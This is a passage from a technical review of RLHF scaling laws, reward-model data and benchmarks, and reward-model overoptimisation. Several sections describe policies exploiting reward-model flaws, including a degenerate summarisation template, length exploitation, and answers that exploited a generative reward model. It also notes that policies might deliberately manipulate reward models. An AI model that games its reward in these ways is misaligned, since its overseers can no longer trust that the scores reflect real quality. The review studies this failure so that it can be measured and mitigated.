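L = 0.9 · N^(−0.0425)

L = 2.4 · C^(−0.0342)

Doubling the model therefore lowers the loss by 2.9%, and ten times as much computation lowers it by 7.6%. Kaplan and colleagues' figures for pretraining were about 5% and 11%, though the two losses measure different things. The fits have R² values of about 0.99, the closest reward modelling has come to the straight-line scaling laws of pretraining. But the loss measures error in matching answers to their authors, so the laws do not show how much better the model becomes at predicting human preferences. The released models, at 1.8 and 7 billion parameters, are also larger than any used in the fit.

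An experiment with an 8-billion-parameter policy separates the effect of the POLAR training stage from the effect of the reference answers. The policy averaged 56.5 across 20 benchmarks before reinforcement learning. An ordinary reward model with 7 billion parameters raised this to 59.7, adding reference answers raised it to 60.8, and adding the POLAR training stage raised it to 63.2. The training stage contributed more than the references, but part of the method's advantage over ordinary reward models comes from giving the reward model a good answer first.

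### Checked pairs and unchecked pairs

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, gathered 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources and trained reward models of up to 8 billion parameters on the 26 million that passed their checks. People first verified a small set of labels over eight rounds. Language models, given the human-checked examples, then labelled similar pairs, and each round concentrated on the kinds of pair that the current reward model got wrong. This produced about a million pairs. Reward models and language models filtered the rest without human help.

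In an early version with 16 million pairs, adding 12 million unchecked pairs to the small starting dataset did not improve the reward model. Adding checked pairs kept improving it, and an 8-billion-parameter model trained on about 290,000 of them beat the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters.

Many of the discarded labels were the wrong way round. When Liu and colleagues reversed labels among the discarded pairs and trained on those pairs too, their best model's average over seven benchmarks rose from 85.8 to 88.6.

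Human checking helped only when raters had notes or tools to work with. The researchers started from a reward model that averaged 71.0. Raters who saw just the conversation and the two answers raised this to 71.4, which could be chance, since scores varied by up to 0.6 between batches of data. Giving raters notes on what a good answer to each prompt should contain raised the average to 72.1. Letting them also use search engines, run code and consult language models raised it to 74.2. In a separate test, filtering by language models without human examples added only 0.1.

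Filtering had different results at OpenAI, where Stiennon and colleagues found that low-confidence labels were less useful than confident ones but still worth keeping, and that dropping the raters who agreed least with researchers did not help. The type of error probably explains the difference. OpenAI had trained and monitored its raters, so most of their mistakes would have been random, and random mistakes tend to cancel out as data grows, while consistent errors in a public dataset do not. The content of the data also matters. Hou and colleagues found that varied prompts helped more than extra answers to the same prompts.

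Larger reward models still scored higher when the data was held constant. Those built on Alibaba's Qwen3 averaged 70.9 at 0.6 billion parameters, 75.2 at 1.7 billion, 77.8 at 4 billion and 79.3 at 8 billion. Most of the improvement came where surface features mislead. On the RM-Bench test, the smallest and largest of these models were about equally accurate when style favoured the better answer (90.3% and 91.9%), but the largest was far more accurate when style favoured the worse answer (70.1% against 54.8%). Changing the starting model had a larger effect than increasing the size from 1.7 billion to 8 billion parameters. A reward model built on Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters and the same data, averaged 85.8.

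Accuracy in predicting Arena visitors' choices also rose with model size, from 65.3% for the smallest Qwen3 model to 70.6% for the largest, and the Llama model reached 77.3%. So larger reward models can get better at predicting subjective preferences, despite the flat results in *WorldPM*. The Skywork data came from many sources, some of which probably resembled Arena's conversations much more closely than StackExchange does.

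### From an accurate reward model to a better policy

Accuracy on preference tests is an imperfect guide to how well a reward model will train a policy. The two POLAR models scored about the same on these tests, but when Dou and colleagues used them to train Llama 3.1 8B, the smaller one raised its average on the 20 benchmarks from 47.4 to 52.7, and the larger one raised it to 56.3. For three other policies, the larger reward model led by 0.6 to 1.9 points. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), larger generative reward models also tended to train better policies.

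Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, measured the relationship under controlled conditions. They trained ten reward models on the same data, reversing a different share of the labels for each. Each model served in turn as the gold reward, with the other nine as proxies, which gave 90 pairs. For each pair, they divided the improvement in gold reward from training on the proxy by the improvement from training on the gold reward itself. If training on the proxy adds 1 point and training on the gold reward adds 2, the ratio is 0.5.

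The rank correlation between a proxy's accuracy and the result was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO, where 1 would mean that accuracy ranked the proxies perfectly. More accurate reward models were usually better, but some with nearly equal accuracy produced quite different policies. The PPO runs had no KL penalty, which makes them a harsher test than normal practice. But these reward models differed only in their faulty labels, and accuracy may be a worse guide when models also differ in size, training data and starting point.

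Part of the trouble is that accuracy depends only on which answer scores higher. Two reward models that rank every pair correctly, one by a margin of 1 and the other by 0.01, both have perfect accuracy. But with β at 0.2, the best policy under the first multiplies the better answer's odds by 148, and under the second by only 1.05. A developer can correct for this by rescaling the scores if every margin is equally small, but not if margins are large on some prompts and tiny on others.

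A benchmark may also test the reward model on the wrong answers. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) notes that during RLHF the reward model scores only the current policy's answers, which may be quite unlike a benchmark's answers from other models. When Wen and colleagues built the test from answers sampled from the model they were about to train, the correlation rose slightly for PPO but fell for best-of-n. The quality of the answers mattered more. For PPO, the most informative tests required the reward model to distinguish very good answers from average ones. For best-of-n, which changes the policy less, tests that separated average answers from poor ones were more useful. Ranking five answers per prompt instead of two also helped a little.

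Another problem with public benchmarks is that developers compete on them. RewardBench, the first widely used one, tests chat, safety and reasoning. Liu and colleagues compared 31 leading open reward models and found that raising a RewardBench score from about 80 to over 90 did not reliably improve results elsewhere. One 27-billion-parameter model scored 95.0 on RewardBench and averaged 67.0 on six other benchmarks, while their own smallest model scored 85.2 and averaged 68.6. Of the top 20 RewardBench models, 16 shared a base model or very similar training data, so much of the apparent progress came from variations on the same work. Liu and colleagues also cite several studies, including one by Frick and colleagues from 2024, that found weak or negative correlations between RewardBench scores and the quality of policies trained with the reward models.

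Predicting results is even harder when users want different things. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) compares how reward models rank on three benchmarks of personal preference with the quality of the policies they produce. For PPO, the rank correlation was 0.37 for the paper's new benchmark, and 0.03 and 0.14 for the other two. These values are consistent with ranking only six reward models, and with so few, the differences between the benchmarks could easily be due to chance.

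*RewardBench 2* (2025) concludes that good reward model accuracy is necessary but not sufficient for RLHF. It finds that benchmark scores are a reasonable guide to choosing a reward model for best-of-n. For PPO, the result also depends on the developer's training setup, so the paper recommends applying the top-ranked model's training recipe in one's own pipeline rather than just downloading the model.

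Researchers can also directly measure how much a reward model improves the policy, rather than how accurate it is. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) replaces human raters with a 70-billion-parameter reward model, which labels between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The paper trains smaller reward models on these comparisons and records how much the large model's score rises when the smaller ones choose the answers. Because the large model provides both the labels and the final score, researchers can repeat the test with any amount of data without hiring raters, but the result depends on how well that model represents people.

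## How far a policy can be optimised against a reward model

Reinforcement learning moves a policy towards whatever the reward model scores highly, including text it scores highly by mistake. Past some point, the proxy reward may keep rising while the gold reward falls, which researchers call overoptimisation. Developers want to know when that point comes, how much the policy can improve before then, and whether a larger reward model or more comparisons would delay it.

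### A summariser that scored too well

In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of policies against an early version of their reward model, each with a different KL penalty, and asked human raters to compare the policies' summaries with the human-written references. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With weaker penalties, the policies moved further from the SFT model, and the reward model predicted that raters would like their summaries more, but raters liked them less. Eventually the reward model's scores were anti-correlated with human preference.

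In the published samples, a policy with a KL divergence of about 250 summarised a Reddit user's complaint that a landlord had left a fridge broken for a month. The summary began "landlord stubbornly postponees gettin fridge repair despite tried reasonable compromise offer???" and ended with a plea for help. The policy used much the same words to summarise posts about gymnastics, a roommate's rent and old scars. It had learned a template that the reward model scored highly, and used it whatever the post was about. Raters had probably never compared summaries like these, so the reward model had no examples from which to learn that they were bad.

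Scores that are not learned can fail in the same way. When the researchers picked summaries by their ROUGE score, quality also rose and then fell, peaking sooner than with any of the reward models.

### Measuring how far a policy has moved

Anthropic's 2022 assistant project produced a useful way to plot such results, with the reward model's score against the square root of the KL divergence. For much of training, the score rose in nearly a straight line.

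To see why, suppose a policy starts by giving each of two answers a probability of 50%, and the reward is 1 for the first answer and 0 for the second. Raising the first answer's probability to 55% adds 0.05 to the average reward and produces a KL divergence of 0.005. Raising it to 60% adds 0.10, twice as much, and produces a KL divergence of 0.020, four times as much. For small changes, the gain in reward is therefore proportional to the size of the change, and the KL divergence to its square. Anthropic's researchers took the straight line as a sign that most of RLHF makes changes that are small in this sense. They speculated that training in this range may mainly select among things the model could already do.

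The straight line describes only the proxy reward. To test how reliable that reward was without hiring raters at every stage, the researchers split their comparisons in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. They trained policies against the first reward model and also scored the policies' answers with the second. The two scores agreed until about 150,000 training samples, after which the first model's score was higher because the policy was exploiting quirks of the comparisons used to train that model. Larger reward models were more robust, and policies trained against small ones eventually scored poorly with the 52-billion-parameter model.

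This test probably detects overoptimisation late. Both halves of the data came from the same raters, so if those raters liked confident errors, both reward models would score such errors highly and still agree. A policy can also be overoptimised for one objective and underoptimised for another. In an early version of Anthropic's assistant, harmlessness scores had reached the top of the range in the comparison data, while helpfulness scores were still well within the usual range.

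### A model in place of the raters

Tracing the whole curve with human raters would be very expensive, because each point needs enough judgements to detect a small difference. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, therefore replaced the raters with InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model and treated its score as the gold reward. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always preferring the higher-scoring one. They trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these comparisons and kept the rest for testing.

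They then optimised a policy against each proxy, using either best-of-n or PPO, and recorded the proxy and gold rewards throughout. The policy usually had 1.2 billion parameters and had already been through SFT. They set the starting policy's average score to zero and scaled the gold scores to have a standard deviation of 1.

In both cases the gold reward R rose and then fell. With d standing for the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas fitted the curves well:

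best-of-n: R = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b·log d)

The coefficient a describes the initial rise, and b describes the effect that eventually reverses it. Both differ between the two methods and can change with the proxy's size and training data.

Gao and colleagues found these formulas by trial and error. The reinforcement learning formula cannot be right very close to the start, where its slope approaches infinity. Replacing log d with log(1 + d) fixes this but predicted the later part of training much less well. The best-of-n formula passed a stricter test. They chose it after seeing results up to n = 1,000 (a KL divergence of about 6), and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000 (about 10). They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy reward.

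### Where the gold reward peaks

The peak is where the slope of the curve is zero. For best-of-n, R = ad − bd² and the slope is a − 2bd, so

d at the peak = a/(2b), and R at the peak = a²/(4b)

Going twice as far, to d = a/b, brings the gold reward back to where it started.

For reinforcement learning, the slope is a − b·log d − b. This is zero when log d = a/b − 1, so

d at the peak = e^(a/b − 1), and R at the peak = b·e^(a/b − 1)

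The gold reward returns to its starting level at d = e^(a/b), which is 2.7 times the distance to the peak, or 7.4 times the KL divergence at the peak.

Some invented numbers show how differently the two methods behave. For best-of-n, let a = 1 and b = 0.2. The gold reward then peaks at 1.25, when d = 2.5. That is a KL divergence of 6.25, which takes about 1,400 samples per prompt. Sixteen samples give a gold reward of 0.99, or 79% of the maximum, and 60,000 samples give 1.16. Because the KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of n, a developer who draws far too many samples wastes computation but loses little quality.

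For reinforcement learning, let a = 0.6 and b = 0.2. The gold reward peaks at 1.48, where d = e² = 7.4 and the KL divergence is 55. If a better reward model lowers b by a tenth, to 0.18, the peak rises to 1.86 and moves to a KL divergence of 106. A modest improvement in the reward model can therefore allow much more training. This sensitivity also makes the peak hard to forecast, since a 10% error in estimating b would give about half or double the correct KL divergence.

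### What moves the peak

Larger proxies gave better results. For reinforcement learning, the coefficient *a* had the same value for every proxy size, and *b* fell by roughly the same amount each time the proxy doubled in size. A larger proxy therefore allows a longer run and produces a better policy. For best-of-n, both coefficients changed smoothly with size, which made the peak for each proxy predictable.

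More comparisons also raised the gold reward and reduced overoptimisation, though the coefficients followed a less regular pattern. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did hardly better than chance. Repeating the same data did not help. Guessing gives a test loss of 0.693, and the average was 0.686 after one pass over 2,000 comparisons, 0.684 after four passes over the same 2,000, and 0.655 after one pass over 8,000 different ones. There was weak evidence that reward models with the same test loss are equally robust to optimisation, whether they reached that loss through more data or more parameters.

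The size of the policy had little effect on overoptimisation. A 6-billion-parameter policy started with better answers than the 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from optimisation, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold reward. This was surprising because a more capable policy might have been expected to exploit the proxy sooner. Gao and colleagues tested only these two sizes, and the result may not hold for much larger models, since NVIDIA later reported that its larger policies had become better at exploiting flaws in the reward model.

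The KL penalty also did not increase the gold reward that policies reached at a given KL divergence, although it increased the proxy reward. It only made training settle at a smaller KL divergence, as stopping early would have done. The researchers warn that this result may depend heavily on their training settings, and PPO was still limiting each update. Anthropic had used such a small penalty, 0.001 per unit of KL divergence, that its researchers thought it might be unnecessary.

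KL divergence is a poor scale for comparing methods, because PPO changes the policy in many ways that do not affect the reward. By the usual formula, best-of-n would need about 10^109 samples to reach the KL divergence of 250 at which the summariser broke down, but it starts to overoptimise with a tiny fraction of that many samples. Best-of-n and PPO looked much more alike when Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward, although PPO reached a higher peak. Stiennon and colleagues had also found that the two methods produced summaries of similar quality at the same average proxy reward.

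### Why the gold reward falls

Overoptimisation is an example of Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Gao and colleagues distinguish several ways this can happen, two of which correspond roughly to the coefficients a and b.

One is random error. Suppose the proxy reward is the sum of the gold reward and independent noise, both normally distributed with the same variance. An answer that scores 2 points above average on the proxy will then score, on average, 1 point above average on the gold reward, because half of its lead is noise. An answer 4 points above average on the proxy will average 2 points above on the gold reward. The gold reward rises half as fast as the proxy but never falls, so this noise lowers a without producing a peak.

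The fall occurs only if the reward model's errors get worse as the policy's answers become less like the training data. If longer answers were always better in the training comparisons, the reward model may learn to score longer answers higher without limit. Optimisation then produces answers longer than any in the data, at lengths where adding more stops helping and may do harm. Gao and colleagues think this effect mainly accounts for b, and they take the decrease in b as the proxy reward model gets larger as a sign that larger reward models generalise better. They also expect that the formulas may fail for policies that can deliberately manipulate the reward model, which theirs could not.

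One of their examples also shows a weakness in the experiment, because the gold model scored a wrong answer above the correct one. The prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", and the proxy had 12 million parameters. Out of 10 answers, the proxy scored the correct one, a sponge, highest, and its gold score was 0.48. Out of 100, the proxy's top answer was a tornado, with a gold score of −0.34. Out of 30,000, it was a pothole, with a gold score of 0.55.

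The gold model makes mistakes too, and the experiment measures only how far the proxy departs from it, so it doesn't capture any difference between the gold model's judgement and what people want. In the conference version of the paper, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) add that the method gives only a lower bound on overoptimisation, and that it probably underestimates it more as the proxy approaches the gold model in size. The underestimate is therefore probably greatest for the larger proxies, whose results look most encouraging.

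It is also unclear how well the formulas describe newer kinds of reward model. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* plots gold scores against KL divergence for reward models that write out their verdicts, but its divergence records are incomplete and it does not fit a law to the data.

### Overoptimisation without a separate reward model

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested whether overoptimisation also occurs with DPO, which never queries a separate reward model, and with two related methods, IPO and SLiC. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on the Reddit summarisation data, using seven values of β for each method, and had GPT-4 compare the models' summaries with the human-written ones.

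For all three methods, win rates rose and then fell as the policies moved further from the starting model. With the loosest constraints, policies did best only a quarter of the way through a single pass over the training data and got worse over the rest of it.

The methods differ in how they treat the margin x, which is β times the amount by which training has raised the log-probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one:

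DPO: loss = −log sigmoid(x)

IPO: loss = (x − 1)²

SLiC: loss = max(0, 1 − x)

As the margin x between the two answers grows from 1 to 3, the DPO loss falls from 0.31 to 0.05, and widening the margin further always lowers it. The IPO loss rises from 0 to 4 over the same range, so training moves the margin back towards 1. IPO policies did stay closer to the starting model and overoptimised less. SLiC behaved much like DPO; its loss gives no incentive to widen the margin past 1, but it doesn't penalise a wider one.

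Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also fitted these results when GPT-4's win rates replaced the gold reward. Its error was half that of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in d, the shape of the best-of-n formula, fitted about as well. The results therefore support a rise and fall in d but do not show which formula is right.

The explanation must be partly different from the one for RLHF, since there is no reward model to give misleading scores to unfamiliar text. Rafailov and colleagues point out that the DPO loss leaves most of the policy undetermined. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, A, B and C. One rater prefers A to B, another prefers B to A, and nobody sees C. If the starting policy gives A and B equal probability, the loss is lowest when the trained policy also gives them equal probability. It could give each of them 50%, or give each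 1% and C 98%. The comparisons don't rule out the second policy, however bad C may be. When the researchers trained small networks on an artificial problem with a single comparison, all three methods moved probability onto sequences that were not in the data.

Model size mattered more here than in Gao and colleagues' experiments. The 1-billion-parameter model overoptimised almost at once, while the 6.9-billion-parameter model trained with IPO hardly overoptimised at all. The two findings are compatible because in DPO the policy also serves as the reward model. Enlarging it is like enlarging both models, and larger reward models are more robust.

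Smaller models also relied more on length, which is an easy feature to learn. Correcting for length in the loss changed the shape of the curve but did not prevent overoptimisation, so length was only one of the features that training exaggerated.

### Ensembles and repeated rounds

One possible remedy is to train several reward models and distrust answers that they score very differently. Suppose three models score a strange answer 3.0, 0.4 and 0.1, and an ordinary answer 1.1, 1.0 and 0.9. The strange answer has the higher average, 1.17 against 1.0, but the ordinary one wins if the developer compares their lowest scores. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) tested ensembles in Gao and colleagues' setting, with a large reward model as the gold standard, and found that they reduced overoptimisation. Ensembles are an alternative to a larger reward model, which a developer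 may be unable to build for lack of a larger pretrained model.

Ensembles can only catch mistakes that their members do not share. Reward models trained on the same comparisons from the same pretrained model may all learn to overvalue length, and they will then all score a long, bad answer too highly. The title of another 2023 paper, by Eisenstein and colleagues, states that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

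Fresh comparisons, which Anthropic and Meta collected weekly, deal with shared mistakes more directly. Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the benefit. Suppose a developer covers a total distance d in k equal rounds and trains a new reward model before each one. If a and b stay the same and the distances simply add up, the final gold reward is

R = d(a − b·log d + b·log k)

Using k rounds adds b·d·log k to the gold reward. In the earlier example, with a = 0.6, b = 0.2 and d = 7.4, covering the distance in four rounds would add 2.05 to a gold reward of 1.48. This is surely too optimistic. Because the formula is impossibly steep near the start, it implies that ever more and shorter rounds would bring unlimited gains. The formula supports renewing the reward model, but a developer cannot use it to decide how often to do so.

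Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran repeated rounds of RLHF on AlpacaFarm, a benchmark that simulates human feedback. Overoptimisation tended to decrease from round to round as the reward models came closer to the true preferences. However, with some choices of starting policy for each round, the policy often failed to recover from overoptimisation in an early round. Correcting the reward model with new comparisons therefore may not repair a policy that has already trained on the old one.

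### How much improvement the comparisons allow

Gao and colleagues' formulas contain no explicit term for the number of comparisons. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* supplies one. In this paper, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias at MIT imagine a large stock of possible answers, whose gold rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each answer suits a given prompt with probability p. The developer has M comparisons and may move the policy an average KL divergence of K from a starting policy that chooses without regard to reward. Whatever method the developer uses, the improvement in average gold reward obeys

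gain ≤ σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The proof has two halves, one for each quantity in the brackets.

The first half concerns K. A standard inequality applies to any two distributions P and Q and any quantity f: the average of f under P is at most the KL divergence of P from Q plus the logarithm of the average of e^f under Q. Let P be the trained policy, Q the starting policy, and f the reward's distance from its mean, multiplied by some positive number t. Under the starting policy the rewards are normally distributed, so the logarithm is at most t²σ²/2. Dividing everything by t gives

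gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2

This holds for every t, and the right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, which gives the bound σ√(2K).

The second half concerns the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers. They reveal nothing about any other answer, so choosing one of the others gains nothing on average. The policy can therefore do no better than pick the best suitable answer that appears in the comparisons, and the average number of these is at most 2pM. Let Z be the gain from that best answer, or zero if none is above average. Then e^(tZ) is at most 1 plus the sum of e^(t·gain) over all the suitable answers, which averages at most (1 + 2pM) · e^(t²σ²/2). The average of Z cannot exceed the logarithm of the average of e^(tZ) divided by t, so

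gain ≤ log(1 + 2pM)/t + tσ²/2

This is the earlier inequality with log(1 + 2pM) in place of K, and choosing the best t gives the other half of the result.

With 300,000 comparisons and p = 0.01, log(1 + 2pM) is 8.7. The gain is at most 2σ at a KL divergence of 2, and at most 4.2σ at 8.7. A larger KL divergence cannot raise this limit unless the developer collects more comparisons, and doubling their number raises it only to 4.3σ. The practical advice is to let the KL divergence grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

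The researchers also show that a developer can come close to this upper bound by comparing every pair within a small set of answers. For example, 300,000 comparisons are enough to rank 774 answers completely. For large K and M, the result is within a factor of √2 of the bound. Noisy labels change neither the bound nor the rate of growth, but the guaranteed gain depends on the amount of noise.

The theory explains why improvement slows down, but it does not predict that the gold reward will fall. The proxy in the proof is the expected gold reward given the comparisons, so a policy's proxy and gold rewards are equal in expectation. Real reward models lack this property, particularly on unfamiliar answers, so more optimisation can make the policy worse.

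### Testing the logarithm

The researchers tested the formula using a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of raters. They drew comparisons from 600 answers to each of 1,000 Arena prompts, all generated by a 4-billion-parameter model. They trained proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons. They then used each proxy to select from up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts, and recorded the highest gold reward across all values of n, the number of answers sampled. They also tried reweighting the sampled answers by an exponential of their proxy score, which approximates the best policy under a KL penalty.

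They fitted four formulas to the peak gold reward, each linear in a different function of M. The table shows R², the share of the variation each formula explains, for four of the ten settings.

| Proxy | Labels | Method | √(log M) | log M | √M | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | Exact | Best-of-n | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6 billion | Noisy | Best-of-n | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
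| 1.7 billion | Noisy | Best-of-n | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |
| 4 billion | Exact | Reweighting | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

The results clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or √M, but they barely distinguish √(log M) from log M because the two functions have nearly the same shape over this range. When scaled to agree at 600 and 300,000 comparisons, they differ near the middle by only 4% of the total rise. With exact labels, the predicted formula, √(log M), fitted significantly better than log M for the two larger proxies but not for the smallest. With noisy labels, log M fitted slightly better for the smallest proxy.

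Under either formula, extra comparisons bring small returns. Increasing their number 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000, raises √(log M) only from about 2.5 to 3.6. The choice of formula matters at larger scales. Repeating the improvement from that 500-fold increase would take about 150 million comparisons if log M is right and about 1.2 billion if √(log M) is right. The slow growth is consistent with the small gains in reward-model accuracy from each doubling of the data.

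The good fit does not confirm the theory behind the formula. In the proof, comparisons give information only about the answers they contain, but every answer in the test was new to the proxies. The proxies could improve the choice only by generalising from similar text, which the theory represents very crudely through p. The number of prompts also grew with the number of comparisons, from two prompts to 1,000, so part of the benefit may have come from the variety of prompts. A developer who collected more comparisons on the same prompts might gain less.

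As in Gao and colleagues' study, the judge was a model, and the researchers say that human preferences and policy training should be tested next. Training could change the results considerably, because both of their methods only select among answers written by the original model. Best-of-8,192 has a KL divergence of about 8 from the original model, and reweighting 8,192 samples cannot exceed about 9. The summariser that wrote about the landlord's fridge had reached 250. Reinforcement learning gets that far because each update builds on earlier ones, so it can produce text that would hardly ever appear among thousands of samples from the starting model.

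## Whether larger policies, larger reward models and longer training pay off

A developer with spare computing power can sample more answers to each prompt, train on more prompts, or enlarge the reward model or the policy. Hou and colleagues, at Tsinghua University and the Chinese company Zhipu AI, trained more than 20 models to test all four. They concluded that RLHF does not scale as effectively as pretraining. Several later studies report better results from scaling, especially with larger reward models, but they measured different things.

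### Four ways to spend more computation

Most of the experiments used GLM4-9B, an open model with 9 billion parameters. The training data was about 40% general chat, 30% mathematics and 30% code. One reward model covered everything, but it learned from two kinds of label. For chat, it trained on comparisons with the usual loss. For mathematics and code, it trained on whether each answer was correct, by minimising

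loss = −[c log s + (1 − c) log(1 − s)]

where c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and s is the model's score, between 0 and 1. Scoring a correct answer 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11, and scoring it 0.1 gives 2.30.

The table shows how the 9-billion-parameter policy scored after PPO with each of two sizes of reward model. MATH and GSM8K test mathematics, GPQA tests graduate-level science, LiveCodeBench tests programming and MMLU tests general knowledge.

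| Reward model | Answers per prompt | MATH | GPQA | LiveCodeBench | GSM8K | MMLU | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT only) | – | 48.2 | 27.8 | 21.0 | 85.3 | 71.4 | 50.7 |
| 9 billion | 4 | 51.4 | 30.1 | 24.0 | 85.0 | 71.0 | 52.3 |
| 9 billion | 16 | 52.8 | 31.5 | 24.3 | 85.5 | 71.1 | 53.0 |
| 32 billion | 4 | 53.5 | 32.6 | 24.3 | 86.5 | 70.4 | 53.5 |
| 32 billion | 16 | 53.3 | 33.0 | 25.0 | 87.2 | 69.4 | 53.6 |

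With four answers per prompt, the larger reward model raised the average by 1.2 points. Increasing the answers from four to sixteen raised it by 0.7 points with the smaller reward model and 0.1 with the larger one. Hou and colleagues also tried one, two and eight answers, and most of the benefit came from increasing the number from one to four. They recommend four to eight answers and a larger reward model. Replacing PPO with GRPO changed the averages by no more than 0.3 points.

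The larger reward model did not help on every test. MMLU scores fell by up to two points, a small alignment tax. The researchers also tested chat in Chinese on AlignBench, after removing its mathematics and reasoning questions. The smaller reward model did clearly better there, and sampling 16 answers per prompt lowered the score. Hou and colleagues suggest that the larger model may have overfitted the noise in the human comparisons. Correctness labels contain much less of this noise, which would explain the larger model's gains in reasoning.

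The test of longer training used more than 200,000 prompts. The proxy reward rose steadily throughout the run, but scores on MATH and LiveCodeBench rose quickly at first and then hardly at all. Most of the later computation therefore improved only the proxy reward.

Faults in the reward model may not be the only cause of this plateau. Reasoning scores rose much more when the researchers used the reward models for best-of-n than when they used them for PPO with the same number of answers. So the reward models could pick out better answers from those the policy already wrote, but PPO did not train the policy to write such answers reliably on the first attempt.

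Hou and colleagues varied the size of the policy. With a 32-billion-parameter reward model, the average gain on MATH, LiveCodeBench and GPQA fell from 4.4% for the 9-billion-parameter policy to 1.9% for the 200-billion-parameter one. The gain was also smaller for larger policies when they used a 200-billion-parameter reward model.

The reward model's training data was one part of the pipeline that scaled well. Hou and colleagues trained reward models on solutions to 11,000 mathematics questions, varying either the number of questions or the number of solutions to each. For the same total number of examples, sets with more questions produced better reward models. (Five solutions to every question and 40 solutions to an eighth of the questions both make 55,000 examples.) Best-of-n accuracy rose almost linearly as they added questions. They tested this only in mathematics. For training the policy,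 by contrast, they recommend a moderate number of good prompts.

### Why larger policies gained less

The gains of 4.4% and 1.9% come from reasoning tests, in subjects where the reward model had learned from correctness labels. They are therefore weak evidence of how much a larger policy gains from human preferences. On AlignBench, where the reward model had learned only from comparisons, the results differed enough that it is unsafe to assume the same pattern.

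Larger policies also start with fewer errors to correct. The 9-billion-parameter model averaged 32% on the three tests before RLHF, so its gain of 4.4 points removed about 6.5% of its errors. The 200-billion-parameter model's gain of 1.9 points removed the same share only if that model started at about 71%. If it started lower, it gained less than the smaller model by this measure too.

The same check is possible with NVIDIA's Nemotron-Cascade project, in which Wang and colleagues trained policies of 8 and 14 billion parameters with the same 72-billion-parameter reward model. On LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, the smaller model rose from 59.6 to 70.3 and the larger one from 66.1 to 75.2. The larger model gained fewer points, but both models' errors fell by about 27%. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, errors fell by 12% for the smaller model and only 4% for the larger one. Having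 less room to improve therefore explains the larger model's smaller gain in programming but not in mathematics.

The results for POLAR, the reward model trained to recognise which answers come from the same policy, allow a wider comparison. Dou and colleagues used seven reward models to train Qwen2.5 policies of 7 and 32 billion parameters, and averaged the results over 20 benchmarks. The larger policy gained fewer points with six of the seven. With one ordinary 27-billion-parameter reward model, for example, the smaller policy gained 2.9 points and the larger one 2.2, although training removed about 6% of each policy's errors. With the best reward model, the 7-billion-parameter POLAR, both policies gained 6.0 points, so training removed a greater share of the larger policy's errors, since it had fewer to begin with.

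These results suggest that larger policies often gain fewer points, but that much of the difference reflects their higher starting scores. Larger policies may also need better reward models. Switching from the small POLAR reward model to the large one added 0.6 points for the 7-billion-parameter policy and 1.9 for the 32-billion-parameter one. However, in two other pairs of reward models in the same experiment, switching from the small model to the large one helped the smaller policy slightly more.

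Larger models don't always gain more from reinforcement learning, even when the reward is perfectly reliable. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applied reinforcement learning with checkable rewards to mathematics problems. A model with 4 billion parameters started with a higher score than one with 1 billion, but did not gain more from the training. Adding 10 billion tokens of mathematics and reasoning text to the smaller model's pretraining substantially increased its later gain. How much a model gains from reinforcement learning may depend more on what it has already learned than on its size.

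### Six million prompts

*Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that adding 5 million newly collected prompts to an existing set of 1 million did not improve results at ByteDance either. Performance peaked after about 3,500 training steps and then declined.

Part of the reason was how the reward model scored answers. This generative model compared each answer with a reference and gave 0.5 if the two were equally good. For reasoning problems, the reference was a known correct answer. For other prompts, it was the best of several answers from the SFT model, chosen by an ordinary reward model. About 90% of the new prompts received scores above 0.5, which implied that the policy was regularly beating the references. But when the researchers read the high-scoring answers, they found that many were worse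 than the references and contained patterns that exploited the reward model. These problems were more common and more serious at higher scores.

Shen and colleagues kept only the 10% of new prompts on which the policy scored lowest, a method they call Pre-PPO. They ranked prompts within each subject because scores were higher in some subjects than in others. They also trained on code first, then added mathematics, and then the remaining subjects. Programs checked the answers to tasks such as coding, and a generative reward model scored the rest.

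On the harder of two in-house tests, the two changes together raised the overall score of a 25-billion-parameter policy from 23.9 to 25.1 and that of a 150-billion-parameter policy from 34.0 to 35.4. Human evaluators also scored the larger policy's new version higher, at 67.6 against 64.4. The selection of prompts accounted for most of the larger policy's improvement. The small policy stopped improving after about 2,000 steps with the original data but kept improving until about 4,000 with the selected prompts.

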